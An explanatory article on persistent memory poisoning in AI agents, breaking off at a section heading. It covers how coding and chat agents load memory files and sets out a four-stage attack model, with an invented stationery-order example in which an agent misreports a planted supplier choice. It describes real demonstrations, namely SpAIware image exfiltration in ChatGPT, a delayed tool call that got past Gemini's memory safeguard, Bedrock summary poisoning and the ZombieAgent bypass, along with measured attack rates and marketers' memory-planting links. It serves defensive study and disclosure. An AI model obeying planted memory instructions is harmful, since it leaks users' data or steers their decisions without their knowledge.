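# Persistent memory poisoning in AI agents

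## How saved files carry an injection into later sessions

Memory poisoning is an attack on AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read material, operate tools such as a browser or a command line, and carry out tasks for a user. The attacker gets false or hostile text into something the agent keeps, such as a notes file, a list of preferences or a database of past conversations. Days or weeks later, the agent reads that text again and acts on it. By then, the web page or email that first carried it may no longer exist.

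Persistent memory poisoning grows out of prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and sometimes confuses the two. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read. For example, an agent asked to summarize a web page may also do what the page's author wanted. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* that the usual benchmarks for such attacks stay inside a single session, meaning one bounded run of an agent. Each session begins with a fresh context, which is all the text the model can see at a given step. When the session ends, the context disappears, along with any injection that existed only there. Persistent state is everything that outlives a session and that a later session can read, such as files, databases and settings.

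Agents keep persistent state so that users don't have to explain the same project, habits and corrections every day. Anthropic advises users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to write down whatever they would otherwise explain again, such as build commands, naming conventions, or a correction they have typed twice. Personal assistants keep more, including user profiles, long-term preferences, task history, and even the agent's own persona, according to *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes a loop in which the stored state shapes the agent's context, and the agent may edit the stored state as it works. An agent needs this loop to learn from its work, but the loop also gives attackers an opening, because the same run that reads a stranger's web page can write to the agent's notes.

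### What the harness loads when a session starts

The harness is the software around the model that loads files, runs tools and manages sessions. When a developer starts Claude Code in a project folder, the harness looks for instruction files, which hold standing rules for the agent, before the developer types anything. It finds them by name and location alone. An organisation may have installed one for everyone who uses the machine, and the developer may keep a personal one in the home directory. The harness then collects every CLAUDE.md and CLAUDE.local.md from the top of the file system down to the project folder. It joins all these files end to end, so if two conflict, the model gets both and may follow either. If the path has no project file of this kind, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md instead, a name that other coding agents also use.

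The harness also loads MEMORY.md, where the agent itself records what it should remember. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. MEMORY.md is an index to topic files, each of which is loaded only when the model opens it.

According to Anthropic, the CLAUDE.md text is sent as a user message after the system prompt, which holds the product makers' instructions for every session. The developer's request comes last. The model receives the system prompt, the saved files and the request as one continuous text. If the agent copied a line from a web page into its notes during an earlier session, that line appears among notes drawn from the developer's own corrections, in the same format.

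Xie and colleagues write this assembly as a formula:

*C* = *A*(*I*, *H*, *p*, *q*)

Here *C* is the context at a given step and *A* is the harness's procedure for building it. The procedure uses the makers' instructions *I*, the history of the current session *H*, the current input *q*, and *p*, the portion of the whole persistent state *P* that the system has fetched for this step. An attacker who gets text into *P* gains nothing until some of that text appears in *p*.

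Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles its instructions from files once per run. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it looks first in the user's Codex home directory, then in each folder from the project root down to the current one, taking at most one file per folder. If a folder has both AGENTS.override.md and AGENTS.md, Codex uses the override. It joins the files with those nearest the current folder last, and by default stops adding files once the total reaches 32 KiB.

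Codex also keeps notes if the user enables them. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a background process that turns earlier conversations into local files for Codex to use in later sessions. *Codex CLI Memories* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how this works. By default, a small model condenses a conversation once it has been idle for six hours. A later pass merges the condensed conversations into two files, MEMORY.md and memory_summary.md, and Codex includes memory_summary.md in the system prompt of future sessions. A summary of a past conversation can therefore end up in a more prominent position than Claude Code gives to its users' own instruction files. Users can choose a setting that excludes conversations that used web search or outside tools. OpenAI also warns, in *Chronicle*, that an optional feature that builds memories from the user's screen increases the risk of prompt injection.

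OpenClaw is a personal agent that people typically use through a chat interface. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists AGENTS.md for operating instructions, SOUL.md for persona and tone, IDENTITY.md for the agent's name and manner, and USER.md for the user's preferences. MEMORY.md, the long-term memory, belongs only in the user's main private session, not in group chats. By default, the harness cuts each file at 20,000 characters, or 4,000 for USER.md, and the whole set at 60,000. OpenClaw's *System prompt* explains that the harness puts the text directly into the prompt, so the model needs no separate step to read it. The harness also records who or what wrote to MEMORY.md and USER.md and, according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, leaves out a file whose record is marked untrusted.

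OpenClaw's agent writes its observations into daily notes, one file per day, and normally reads them only by searching. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* lists these notes as never loaded automatically and treats that as a security property. But the *Memory overview* says that the notes from today and yesterday load automatically when the user starts afresh with a bare reset command. This exception is small, but it matters because anything the agent recorded from yesterday's web reading would be in those notes.

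### Four routes back into the context

These products reuse saved material in later sessions in four ways, which differ in how many conditions an attack needs to succeed.

Always-loaded files enter the context at the start of every session, whatever the task. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes them as high-risk because they load without the agent having to judge them relevant. They also tend to hold rules, so a planted rule doesn't stand out.

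Agents load other files only when needed. Claude Code does this with topic files and with CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, which load once the agent accesses something in the same subfolder. Gadgil and colleagues built a test workspace in which the always-loaded file told the agent to read several other files about behaviour and preferences. Those files entered the context only if the agent followed that instruction, so a payload (the text that the attacker wants stored or obeyed) in one of them might never reach the model.

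A searchable memory store holds many short entries and returns the ones that resemble a query. Some systems use a vector database, which compares texts by meaning, and OpenClaw's search combines meaning with exact keywords. To be retrieved, the attacker's text must resemble a request that the attacker cannot see in advance. OpenClaw also has an intermediate arrangement, in which an entry in MEMORY.md or USER.md may carry trigger phrases. The harness compares each incoming message with these phrases and adds the entry if the match is strong enough.

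Startup hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at fixed moments. Claude Code runs its hooks as shell commands whether or not the model would have chosen to, so a hostile hook can act without the model calling it. Whatever a session-start hook prints can also go into the model's context. In OpenClaw, an optional hook works through a checklist named BOOT.md each time the Gateway, the agent's central process, starts.

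### An invented example in four stages

Xie and colleagues divide a persistent attack into injection, persistence, incorporation (or reloading) and activation.

The manager of a small architects' office asks an agent to compare prices for printer paper. One shop, Pinebrook Paper, has put a line on its page telling AI assistants that this customer has already chosen Pinebrook as its regular supplier. The agent opens the page, and the line enters its context (injection). After the task, the agent writes in its memory file, in its own words, that the office prefers Pinebrook for stationery (persistence). Three weeks later, the manager asks for a box of envelopes in a new session, and the harness loads the memory file as it always does (reloading). The agent orders from Pinebrook without comparing prices and reports that it used the usual supplier (activation).

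The attack can fail at any of these steps. The agent may recognise the line as advertising and save only the prices. It may save the claim in a topic file that it never opens again, or so far down MEMORY.md that the line falls beyond the 200-line limit. The manager may ask for the cheapest envelopes on the market, in which case the false preference has no effect that day but could still affect a later, vaguer request. In each case the manager sees an ordinary stationery order, but the failures call for different fixes, so Xie and colleagues measure each step separately. The write rate is the share of attempts that get stored, the reload rate is the share of stored payloads that are later loaded, and the activation rate is the share of loaded payloads that change behaviour. The end-to-end success rate is the share of all attempts that pass every step.

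OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes a similar but more dangerous case, in which a web page contains an instruction to note as important that the agent should always run scripts from the page's domain. According to OpenClaw, the summary of the page goes into the daily notes with an untrusted label. The attack would then fail at reloading, because the label keeps the summary out of MEMORY.md and out of automatic loading, and a deliberate search returns it only wrapped in a warning.

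Everything here depends on provenance, the record of where a stored entry came from. According to the same document, OpenClaw does not yet track where content originated within a turn that the owner starts. Text that the agent derives from a web page takes the class of whoever sent the message. In the stationery example the sender is the office manager, so the note about Pinebrook could pass as coming from a trusted source. That limit is hard to reconcile with the walk-through's confident ending.

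### What changes when the injection lasts

Unlike an ordinary injection, a persistent one can cause harm when the attacker's content is no longer in front of the agent. Xie and colleagues assume an attacker with no special access, who cannot edit the agent's files directly or force the harness to load anything. The attacker does not need to know what the user will ask for later, or still be active when the user asks.

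The delay also makes the cause hard to find. Codex can write its background summaries hours after the user has stopped working. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, so the note about Pinebrook may outlast the record of the session that produced it.

The agent read Pinebrook's page only once, but the note can influence every later order for stationery. The loop that Zhang and colleagues describe can make this worse, because an agent that logs "ordered from Pinebrook, usual supplier" creates new evidence for a preference that nobody had. OpenClaw tries to prevent some of this by marking text retrieved from memory so that the harness does not save it again as a new fact.

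The saved note would remain even if Pinebrook took its page down. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* explains that even a purpose-built deletion tool has limits. The tool removes entries that OpenClaw can trace to a chosen session, along with exact quotations from that session. Paraphrases like the invented note can survive if nobody tracked them, as can some of the agent's own free-form edits, outside backups and the stores of other agents.

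However, a stored injection is harder to carry out than an ordinary one, which only has to mislead the agent once. The stored injection has to get through every stage, and the later stages depend on files and requests the attacker does not control. Zhang and colleagues add that the agent must not mention the new memory in its reply, because a user who reads that Pinebrook is now the preferred supplier can object immediately. Someone may also open the file and see the note before the agent uses it.

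### The comparison with cross-site scripting

Cross-site scripting is a similar problem in web security. An attacker gets a website to deliver a hostile script, which the visitor's browser runs as if it belonged to the site. In the reflected form, the script is part of a request, often sent through a doctored link, and the site includes it only in the response to that request. In the stored form, the site saves the script, perhaps as part of a comment, and serves it to everyone who later opens the page.

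Gadgil and colleagues liken ordinary indirect prompt injection to reflected cross-site scripting and memory poisoning to stored cross-site scripting. Xie and colleagues use the same comparison to describe the delay between planting an injection and the harm it causes. They liken the movement of text through files and databases to taint propagation, in which analysts follow untrusted data through a program until it reaches a place where it can do damage.

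The analogy is loose because a browser runs a stored script automatically, while a model may read a stored instruction and decline it or simply not apply it. Anthropic tells users that even their legitimate CLAUDE.md files come with "no guarantee of strict compliance". The comparison with a browser is nearly exact for startup hooks, however.

A script stored in a web comment has to survive more or less intact to run, whereas a claim planted in an agent's memory can still work after a summary rewords it. The script affects other visitors to the page, while a note in Claude Code's machine-local memory affects the same user again. A project's CLAUDE.md is closer to the web case because teams share it through version control, so a bad line in it reaches every colleague who downloads the project.

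Xie and colleagues use the distinction between the two forms to revise the usual classification of prompt injection. Writers on the subject have long sorted attacks by source. An attack is direct if the text arrives as the user's input and indirect if it comes from outside content that the agent reads. How long an attack's influence lasts is independent of its source, so combining the two criteria gives four categories.

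| | Session-bound | Cross-session |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | Someone types text into the chat that overrides the agent's rules, and the effect ends with the session | Someone types a false preference into the chat, the agent saves it, and it steers a later session |
| **Indirect** | A shop's web page skews the price comparison that the agent is making at that moment | A shop's web page causes the agent to save a false supplier preference, which decides a later order |

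Xie and colleagues call the right-hand column cross-session stored prompt injection, a narrower term than memory poisoning. It covers only attacks that start with ordinary contact with the agent and change its behaviour in a later session. A false note that never reloads poisons the memory but does not complete such an attack. Their threat model also excludes a malicious program that edits the agent's files directly, though the harness will load those edits just as readily. Gadgil and colleagues start from a poisoned file, however it came about, and study what the agent does next. Success rates from the two kinds of study are therefore not interchangeable. Xie and colleagues conclude that filtering what comes in is not enough, and that designers must also control how stored text gains authority, the power to guide what the agent does.

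In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit organisation that ranks common software weaknesses, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Gadgil and colleagues report that the list has separate entries for the hijacking of an agent's goals (ASI01) and persistent memory poisoning (ASI06). OpenClaw cites ASI06 in explaining its defences. Gadgil and colleagues criticise the list because it still focuses on attacks within a session and offers no method for testing whether an injection survives into the next.

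## Saved memories in ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon Bedrock Agents

Several early demonstrations of memory poisoning targeted hosted assistants, which keep memories on the vendor's servers rather than in files on the user's machine. OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). ChatGPT saves a memory by calling a tool, and the harness places the saved text in the context of later chats.

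### SpAIware in ChatGPT

In May 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that text on a web page could make ChatGPT call its memory tool and save false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. That distinction made some sense while the worst outcome was that ChatGPT stored false information about its user. A month later, Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration in which a saved memory made ChatGPT leak everything the user typed. He named the attack SpAIware and described it in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red.

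In the demonstration, a user asks ChatGPT to look at a website that contains the attacker's instructions. ChatGPT then saves a memory containing an instruction to include an image from the attacker's server in its answers and to put the user's messages into the image's web address. Every later chat loads this memory. When the app fetches the image to display it, the request sends those messages to the attacker, and the user sees nothing unusual.

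OpenAI had known since April 2023 that images could carry data out of a chat. In December 2023 it introduced a check, called url_safe, that determines whether an address is safe to display. But the check ran in the app itself, and only the web version had it. The iOS app remained vulnerable, as did the macOS and Android apps that followed in 2024. Memory made this weakness more serious, because a leak that used to end with the conversation now started again in each new one.

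In September 2024, OpenAI closed the image-based data exfiltration route in the ChatGPT macOS app with version 1.2024.247. Embrace The Red noted at the time that websites and documents could still write memories. The fix removed one thing that an activated memory could do, but did not change the other three stages of injection, persistence and reloading. An attacker could still use a saved memory to make ChatGPT mislead its user. Users could review their saved memories, turn the feature off, or use temporary chats, which do not use saved memories.

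The stored text doesn't need to contain the attacker's final aim. Rehberger's paper *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a memory that sends ChatGPT back to a central server for new instructions. Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* that an attacker could use such a server to direct many compromised ChatGPT instances over time. He also carried out the original attack on a coding agent in Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*. *SpAI-ware*, a later paper by Manuel Herrador and Rehberger cited in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), treats persistent memory as an attack vector for both applications and agents.

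*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a formal model of SpAIware. In the model, each session begins by emptying the context and reading the memory back in, which counts as reading untrusted material, just like opening a stranger's web page. The attack works because the assistant may still fetch images afterwards. The paper also mentions another remedy, which its model cannot assess, in which the assistant refuses to write memories after reading anything untrusted and then trusts its memory.

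### A delayed write in Gemini

Google had built something close to that second remedy into Gemini, which generally does not call certain sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while it processes untrusted data. Rehberger bypassed this safeguard in a demonstration he published on Embrace The Red in 2025, *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini to summarize it. Text planted in the document caused Gemini to add a condition to its summary that it would save false facts about the user if the user gave a certain kind of reply. The summary ended by offering more about Einstein. When Rehberger answered yes, Gemini recorded that he was 102 years old and thought the Earth was flat. The false memories were available in later sessions.

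The write succeeded because of its timing. Gemini would not call the memory tool in the turn when it read the document. In the next turn, the newest input was the user's own reply, so Gemini treated the write as the user's request. The instruction was still in the context from the previous turn, but the safeguard did not link it to the document. OpenClaw's provenance records have a similar weakness. Rehberger had described delayed tool calls about a year earlier in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*.

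Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. Schneider (2026), in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, attributes the low rating to the need for a trigger word from the user, and objects that words like "yes" and "sure" come up in nearly every conversation. This is a good objection, because the planted text can also supply the question that leads the user to say yes. A better argument for a low likelihood is that the user must first bring the hostile document into the chat. Gemini also displays a notice with a link to the saved information when it writes a memory. Users can overlook the notice, but those who see it could delete the entry at once.

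The impact rating depends on what a false memory can do. According to Techzine, Google had responded to earlier delayed attacks by limiting the links that Gemini could display. With no known way left to get data out, Google did not address the delayed calls themselves. OpenAI had made much the same choice. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* later reported another way to get data out: a planted prompt made Gemini's browsing tool send the user's saved information and location to an outside site.

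### Session summaries in Amazon Bedrock Agents

ChatGPT and Gemini each had to call a memory tool before the attacker's text could persist. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building custom agents, can save text without such a call. If the developer enables memory, the service uses a language model to summarize each session when it closes or times out, following a template with instructions to record the user's goals and the assistant's actions. The service then adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in that user's later sessions. Developers can keep summaries for up to 365 days.

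In *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), Royce Lu and Jay Chen of Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how web text could pass through this process. They built a travel chatbot on Amazon's Nova Premier model, using the default templates. A user gave the chatbot a link to a national parks guide. The guide's text entered the session record as the result of a tool call, and the summarizing model received it with the rest of the record at the end of the session.

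Lu and Chen had written the planted text for the summarizing model, so the agent talking to the user answered the question about parks normally and gave no sign of an attack. The summarizing model treated the planted text as part of its own instructions and copied the attacker's orders into the summary under an invented topic, the "validation goal". When the user returned days later to book a trip, the agent made the booking and also used its web-reading tool to send the details to the attacker's server.

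Amazon's default template probably made the attack easier. It instructed the summarizing model never to forget any detail of the conversation, even though part of the conversation could come from a third-party website. It also included earlier summaries with each new conversation, which gave planted text more chances to remain in memory.

Amazon's representatives reviewed the research before publication and replied that developers could easily reduce the risk with existing features, particularly Bedrock Guardrails, a filter that includes a policy against prompt attacks. Lu and Chen had left Guardrails off. Unit 42 agrees that the built-in protections can stop this attack and that the platform has no vulnerability. The experiment therefore shows what can happen in a minimally protected agent, but does not measure how often an attacker could beat the filter. The filter works only if a developer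 enables it and it recognises the hostile text. Another suggested protection, a prompt that screens user input, might miss the attack if the input contains only a harmless request to read a link.

### Summaries made when the context fills up

The same problem can arise before a long session ends. An agent that works for hours may reach the maximum size of its context. Some harnesses then replace the earlier part of the session with a summary written by a model, and the agent continues from that summary.

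An agent may read a hostile web page early in a long coding job. While the page is still in the context, its text appears beside its web address, so the agent has some chance of treating it as third-party text. A summary combines the user's requests, the agent's decisions and the page's claims into a single account. If the summary records that all scripts must come from a certain website, the agent may have no way to tell that the user never said so.

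While the session lasts, this is still an ordinary injection in a different form. It becomes memory poisoning if the harness saves the summary and a later session resumes from it. The optional notes in Codex, which also end up in the system prompt, are already close to the Bedrock design. A safeguard like Gemini's wouldn't help, because the agent makes no memory call for it to block. The summarizing model would have to keep track of where each claim came from or leave out what came from untrusted pages.

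### How often the attack works

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) went beyond single demonstrations and measured each step of the attack on six models. They paired ordinary documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories an attacker might want to plant. Of the 700 pairs, 500 concerned the assistant's behaviour in conversation, such as a made-up preference for a brand. The other 200 concerned an agent's actions, such as where to upload the user's files. Each document carried the same reusable payload, which the researchers had developed on separate material. They counted a write only when a language model judged that the stored memory kept the attacker's meaning.

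The experiment covered two ways of saving memories. In one, the tested model called a memory tool itself, as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do. In the other, a separate memory manager monitored the conversation and selected what to save, which is closer to Bedrock's summaries.

To study later effects, the researchers placed 400 false memories among harmless ones and started new sessions without the original documents. The conversational tests ran for three to six turns, and the agent tests ran in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw. Half of the requests related to the false memory. Testing this stage separately allowed a fair comparison with Claude, which had saved too few false memories on its own to give reliable results.

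| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Write rate, conversation, model saves | 99.8% | 64.2% | 88.6% |
| Write rate, agent actions, model saves | 91.5% | 6.5% | 67.0% |
| Write rate, conversation, separate manager | 75.0% | 13.6% | 54.2% |
| Write rate, agent actions, separate manager | 46.5% | 5.5% | 59.0% |
| Activation rate, conversation, related request | 54% | 69% | 83% |
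| Activation rate, agent actions, related request | 79% | 60% | 89% |

Claude was far less likely than the other models to save a false memory planted in an outside document, especially one about an agent's actions. When an attack failed, Claude often refused openly, while the other models tended to ignore the planted text without comment. But Claude was much less cautious about memories already in its store. It acted on them in 60% of related agent tasks, and in conversation it followed them more often than GPT-5.5 did.

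Part of the difference came from the harness. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false memory in a setup modelled on ChatGPT, but fewer in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini, which present documents and memory tools differently. Claude remained fairly resistant to the agent goals even in the more permissive setups, so Pulipaka and colleagues suggest its safety training may contribute.

A false memory mattered most when the user asked about something related. The main tests used a separate model to choose which memories to load, and across the six models it loaded the false one in 90–98% of related sessions but only 3–18% of unrelated ones. ChatGPT lacks this protection because it places all of its saved memories in the context. Even when a false memory unrelated to the request reached the model, it rarely affected conversations, and it changed agent behaviour in 6–17% of tests.

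*Hidden in Memory* reports that poisoned memories caused the attacker's intended actions in 60–89% of agent evaluations. This is an activation rate for related requests, not an end-to-end success rate. The abstract in the ICML listing describes it as a percentage of successful injections, but the paper's definition counts only memories that had reached the context. The end-to-end success rate for related requests was 41.0–73.9% in conversation and 3.0–66.0% for agent actions, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, it never exceeded 5%.

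The researchers also tested the live websites, using some of the attacks that had worked in the laboratory. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude with Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. Claude's result does not contradict its low write rate, because these attacks had already succeeded in the laboratory. Both results show that the laboratory findings carried over to the deployed products. The researchers did not test Gemini live, so the tests don't show whether the safeguard in Google's app would have stopped the payload.

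Commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to plant, while data theft was among the harder ones. Microsoft (2026) has described how ordinary web links can deliver memory prompts for commercial manipulation.

In October 2026, Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He placed a false compliance rule in a company's document store to get an agent to email a sensitive document to an outsider in a later session. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not store the rule, which fits the low write rates for Claude above. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each, but the test asked only for a draft and they almost never sent any email, so the result did not show that they resisted the attack. When Leong supplied the text of a message and asked the agent to send it, the three models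 leaked in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively. The email tools were simulated, so these figures are not estimates of leaks in deployed products.

### Prompt defences and activation probes

Pulipaka and colleagues tried to stop the writes by changing the prompt. Their simplest defence told the model not to form memories from instructions in outside content. It stopped every attack on Gemini, but GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6% of the conversational memories. After they used automated optimization to improve the wording of the warning, GPT-5.5's write rate fell to 1.2%, and the rates for Claude and Gemini were zero.

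However, attackers can adapt to the optimized warning. When the researchers developed a new payload with the warning in place, the write rate rose to 15.2% on GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% on Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6. It stayed at zero on Claude and Gemini.

Another defence put markers around outside content and reminded the model not to save anything between them. The conversational write rate fell to 4.6% for GPT-5.5 but only to 69.6% for GPT-5.4, a slightly older model from the same company. Developers who relied on this defence would therefore have to retest it whenever they changed models.

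The uneven results are to be expected, because a defensive prompt adds text to the context but does not remove the model's ability to save a memory. The model may still follow the planted instruction instead of the warning. Models differ in which one they follow, and an attacker can look for wording that changes the outcome. The warnings did leave the feature usable, since all the models still saved memories when users asked them to directly.

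The researchers also trained activation probes to detect signs of an attack inside the models. These probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states, or activations, as it processes a document. (These activations are unrelated to the activation rate.) On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation of clean and poisoned documents, the best single-layer probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99 across six models. Some probes passed 0.95 after training on only 125 documents.

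A probe trained on one model scored about the same as guessing when used on another without adjustment. After the researchers mathematically aligned the two models' internal states, the scores rose to 0.74–0.85 for nearly all pairs. The models therefore seem to represent the attack in partly similar ways.

Probes could help because they don't depend on the model's decision about which instructions to follow. But they need access to the model's internal states, which for a hosted assistant normally only the vendor has. They also flag hostile documents whether or not the attack would succeed. In a related analysis of attention, a measure of how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, GPT-OSS-20B gave noticeable weight to the payload but saved none of the false memories in a limited test. A vendor that blocked every flagged document would therefore block some that could not harm that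 model.

### What the vendors have changed

After SpAIware, OpenAI put further limits on what ChatGPT could do with a saved memory. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes these limits and how Radware got around them. ChatGPT would open web addresses only exactly as it received them, so it could no longer add the user's words to an address. It would not open an attacker's address from memory. OpenAI also prevented a chat from using memory after it had used connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail and GitHub.

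Zvika Babo, a researcher at Radware, found that the separation worked in only one direction, because ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connector. He shared a file that made ChatGPT save a rule to open a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user wrote a message. He also found a way to leak data without altering any web address. Babo reported the attack in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI responded by restricting the opening of links from emails.

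Limits on links cannot prevent harm that doesn't involve sending data out. In another of Radware's demonstrations, an attacker changed the medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. The 2026 tests on the live website show that documents could still cause ChatGPT to save false memories after the December fix.

Google's known change also restricted how data could leave, by limiting the links that Gemini displays. For Bedrock Agents, Amazon recommended protections that it already offered. In April 2026 Unit 42 reported a different weakness in AgentCore, Amazon's newer platform for running agents. AgentCore's setup tool created permissions broad enough for one agent to read and poison the memories of every other agent in the same account, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*. Amazon replied that customers should never use those automatically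 created permissions in production.

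## Companies that plant recommendations in assistants' memories

In February 2026, Microsoft reported in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* that ordinary businesses were trying to win customers by getting AI assistants to save memories in their favour, so that the assistants would recommend or cite those businesses in later conversations. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning. Its researchers came across the practice while looking into other kinds of prompt injection. Security researchers have attacked ChatGPT, Gemini and Bedrock Agents in a similar way to expose weaknesses in them.

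### How a summary button can carry a second request

Many websites now place a "Summarize with AI" button beside their articles. The button links to an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity or Grok. These assistants accept links that contain a prompt, so the reader doesn't have to copy or type anything. A recipe site, for example, can use such a link to ask for ingredient substitutions.

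The website's owner writes the prompt and can add a request that the button's label doesn't mention. In the links Microsoft collected, the prompt was typically a request for a summary, followed by a request to remember the company as a trusted source or as the best place to go for a subject such as cryptocurrency. The full address appears when the reader hovers over the button, but it is long and easy to overlook.

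Suppose Pinebrook Paper, the invented stationery shop, puts one of these buttons on its guide to printer paper. The office manager clicks it and gets a useful summary of the guide. The assistant may also save a note that Pinebrook is an authority on stationery, and the manager has no particular reason to look for it.

Accounts differ on whether the reader can stop the prompt before it runs. Microsoft writes that the prompt runs automatically after the click, but in its own demonstration it describes the text as appearing in the assistant's input field. Casey Markee, a consultant to food bloggers, writes in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons* that readers can run the prompt, edit it or ignore it. If the prompt waits in the input field, the reader has a last chance to notice the second request, but if the assistant runs it immediately, the reader may notice only the summary.

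In SpAIware, ChatGPT had to treat text on a web page as an instruction. A prompt prefilled by a link arrives as the user's own message, so an assistant that saves the memory is handling it like any other user request. Claude's low rate of saving memories from planted documents may therefore not carry over to links.

### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software and food. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. One prompt promoted a web address that readers could easily confuse with a well-known site. The most aggressive prompts contained complete marketing copy for the assistant to remember, including product features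 and selling points.

These figures count distinct prompts, not emails, clicks or affected users. Microsoft did not say how many AI links it reviewed, so nobody can calculate what share of them asked the assistant to remember something. A review of email could also miss buttons that appear only on websites. Pixel Envy's *A.I. Responses Under the Influence of Marketers* reports using Microsoft's description to look for live examples and easily finding a dozen. According to Markee, hundreds of bloggers have experimented with AI buttons, although many of those buttons may never ask the assistant to remember anything. The practice of planting recommendations is probably more common than Microsoft's count suggests.

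Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that produce the links. CiteMET is a software package that adds the buttons to a website, and AI Share URL Creator is a web page that generates the links without any programming. Website plugins do the same.

The marketer behind CiteMET openly presented it as a response to falling traffic from Google. *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025) called it "SEO for AI memory", after search engine optimization, the practice of adjusting a website to rank higher in search results. The post suggested that retailers run a campaign before Black Friday so that assistants would already remember a brand when customers asked what to buy. Three days later, *CiteMET Method Part 2* (Yesilyurt, 2025) reported that hundreds of readers had responded and that teams were testing the idea.

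Many of Yesilyurt's sample links are harmless. The links for shops and recipe pages contain prompts to compare products or change the number of servings, with no instruction to remember the site. An AI button alone is therefore not evidence of memory poisoning, and anyone counting cases has to read the prompt behind it.

### Clicks, stored memories and changed answers

Microsoft has strong evidence for the first stage of an attack, because its researchers saw the links and could read what the companies had asked for. They did not report how many people clicked them, although they published a search that customers can run on their own click records.

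The report demonstrates the next stage, persistence, with one invented website, productivityhub. After the researchers used the site's summary button, the assistant's saved memories listed the site as a trusted source. The link in the screenshot leads to Perplexity, according to The Decoder's caption. This shows that such a link could write a memory, but Microsoft did not report how many of the 50 real prompts did so, only that their effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time.

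Microsoft also reported no case in which one of these memories changed an answer to a real user. Its report opens with a story about a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions after a poisoned assistant recommends a cloud provider. Microsoft calls the story hypothetical, and the provider is fictitious. A few lines later Microsoft writes, "This isn't a thought experiment", but it then cites evidence of attempts to plant recommendations, not of resulting purchases. Its examples of a failed investment and an unsafe children's game are also hypothetical.

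The food blog Leite's Culinaria introduced AI buttons and summaries in June 2025. Readers clicked 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions and 745 times for a recipe summary, according to the marketing publication Search Engine Land. Visits to the blog from ChatGPT rose from 232 to 1,835 between comparable five-month periods. However, more people were using AI assistants by the second period, and the figures do not separate out visits that resulted from a saved memory. Markee has so far seen no evidence that the buttons increase AI citations at scale.

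### What a stored preference can do

A later experiment is relevant to the last stage, activation. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) ran 3,000 trials with six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections using a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a given question. In some trials, the harness added one sentence before the question to tell the model that the user liked to read a particular news outlet.

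The outlet named in the memory appeared among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often than in matched trials without a memory. When the memory named a right-leaning outlet, the share rose from 8% to 58% for GPT-6 Luna and from 24% to 78% for GPT-6 Astra. The Claude models already cited most of the ten articles, so the memory mainly moved the preferred outlet higher in the answer. A memory about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect, which suggests that the effect depended on the memory's content.

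Hagar placed the memories directly in the context, so the experiment does not measure how often a link would make an assistant store a memory or how often the assistant would reload it. The memories also concerned news outlets, not products, and stated what the user liked, whereas marketers' prompts more often describe a company as authoritative. Even so, the effect was large enough that a planted recommendation would plausibly work once it reached the context.

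The main missing figures are therefore the write and reload rates for prefilled links. The write rates that Pulipaka and colleagues measured come from documents with a specially developed payload, so they don't fill this gap. A marketer's plain request might succeed less often because nobody has refined it, or more often because it arrives as the user's own message.

### Marketing or attack

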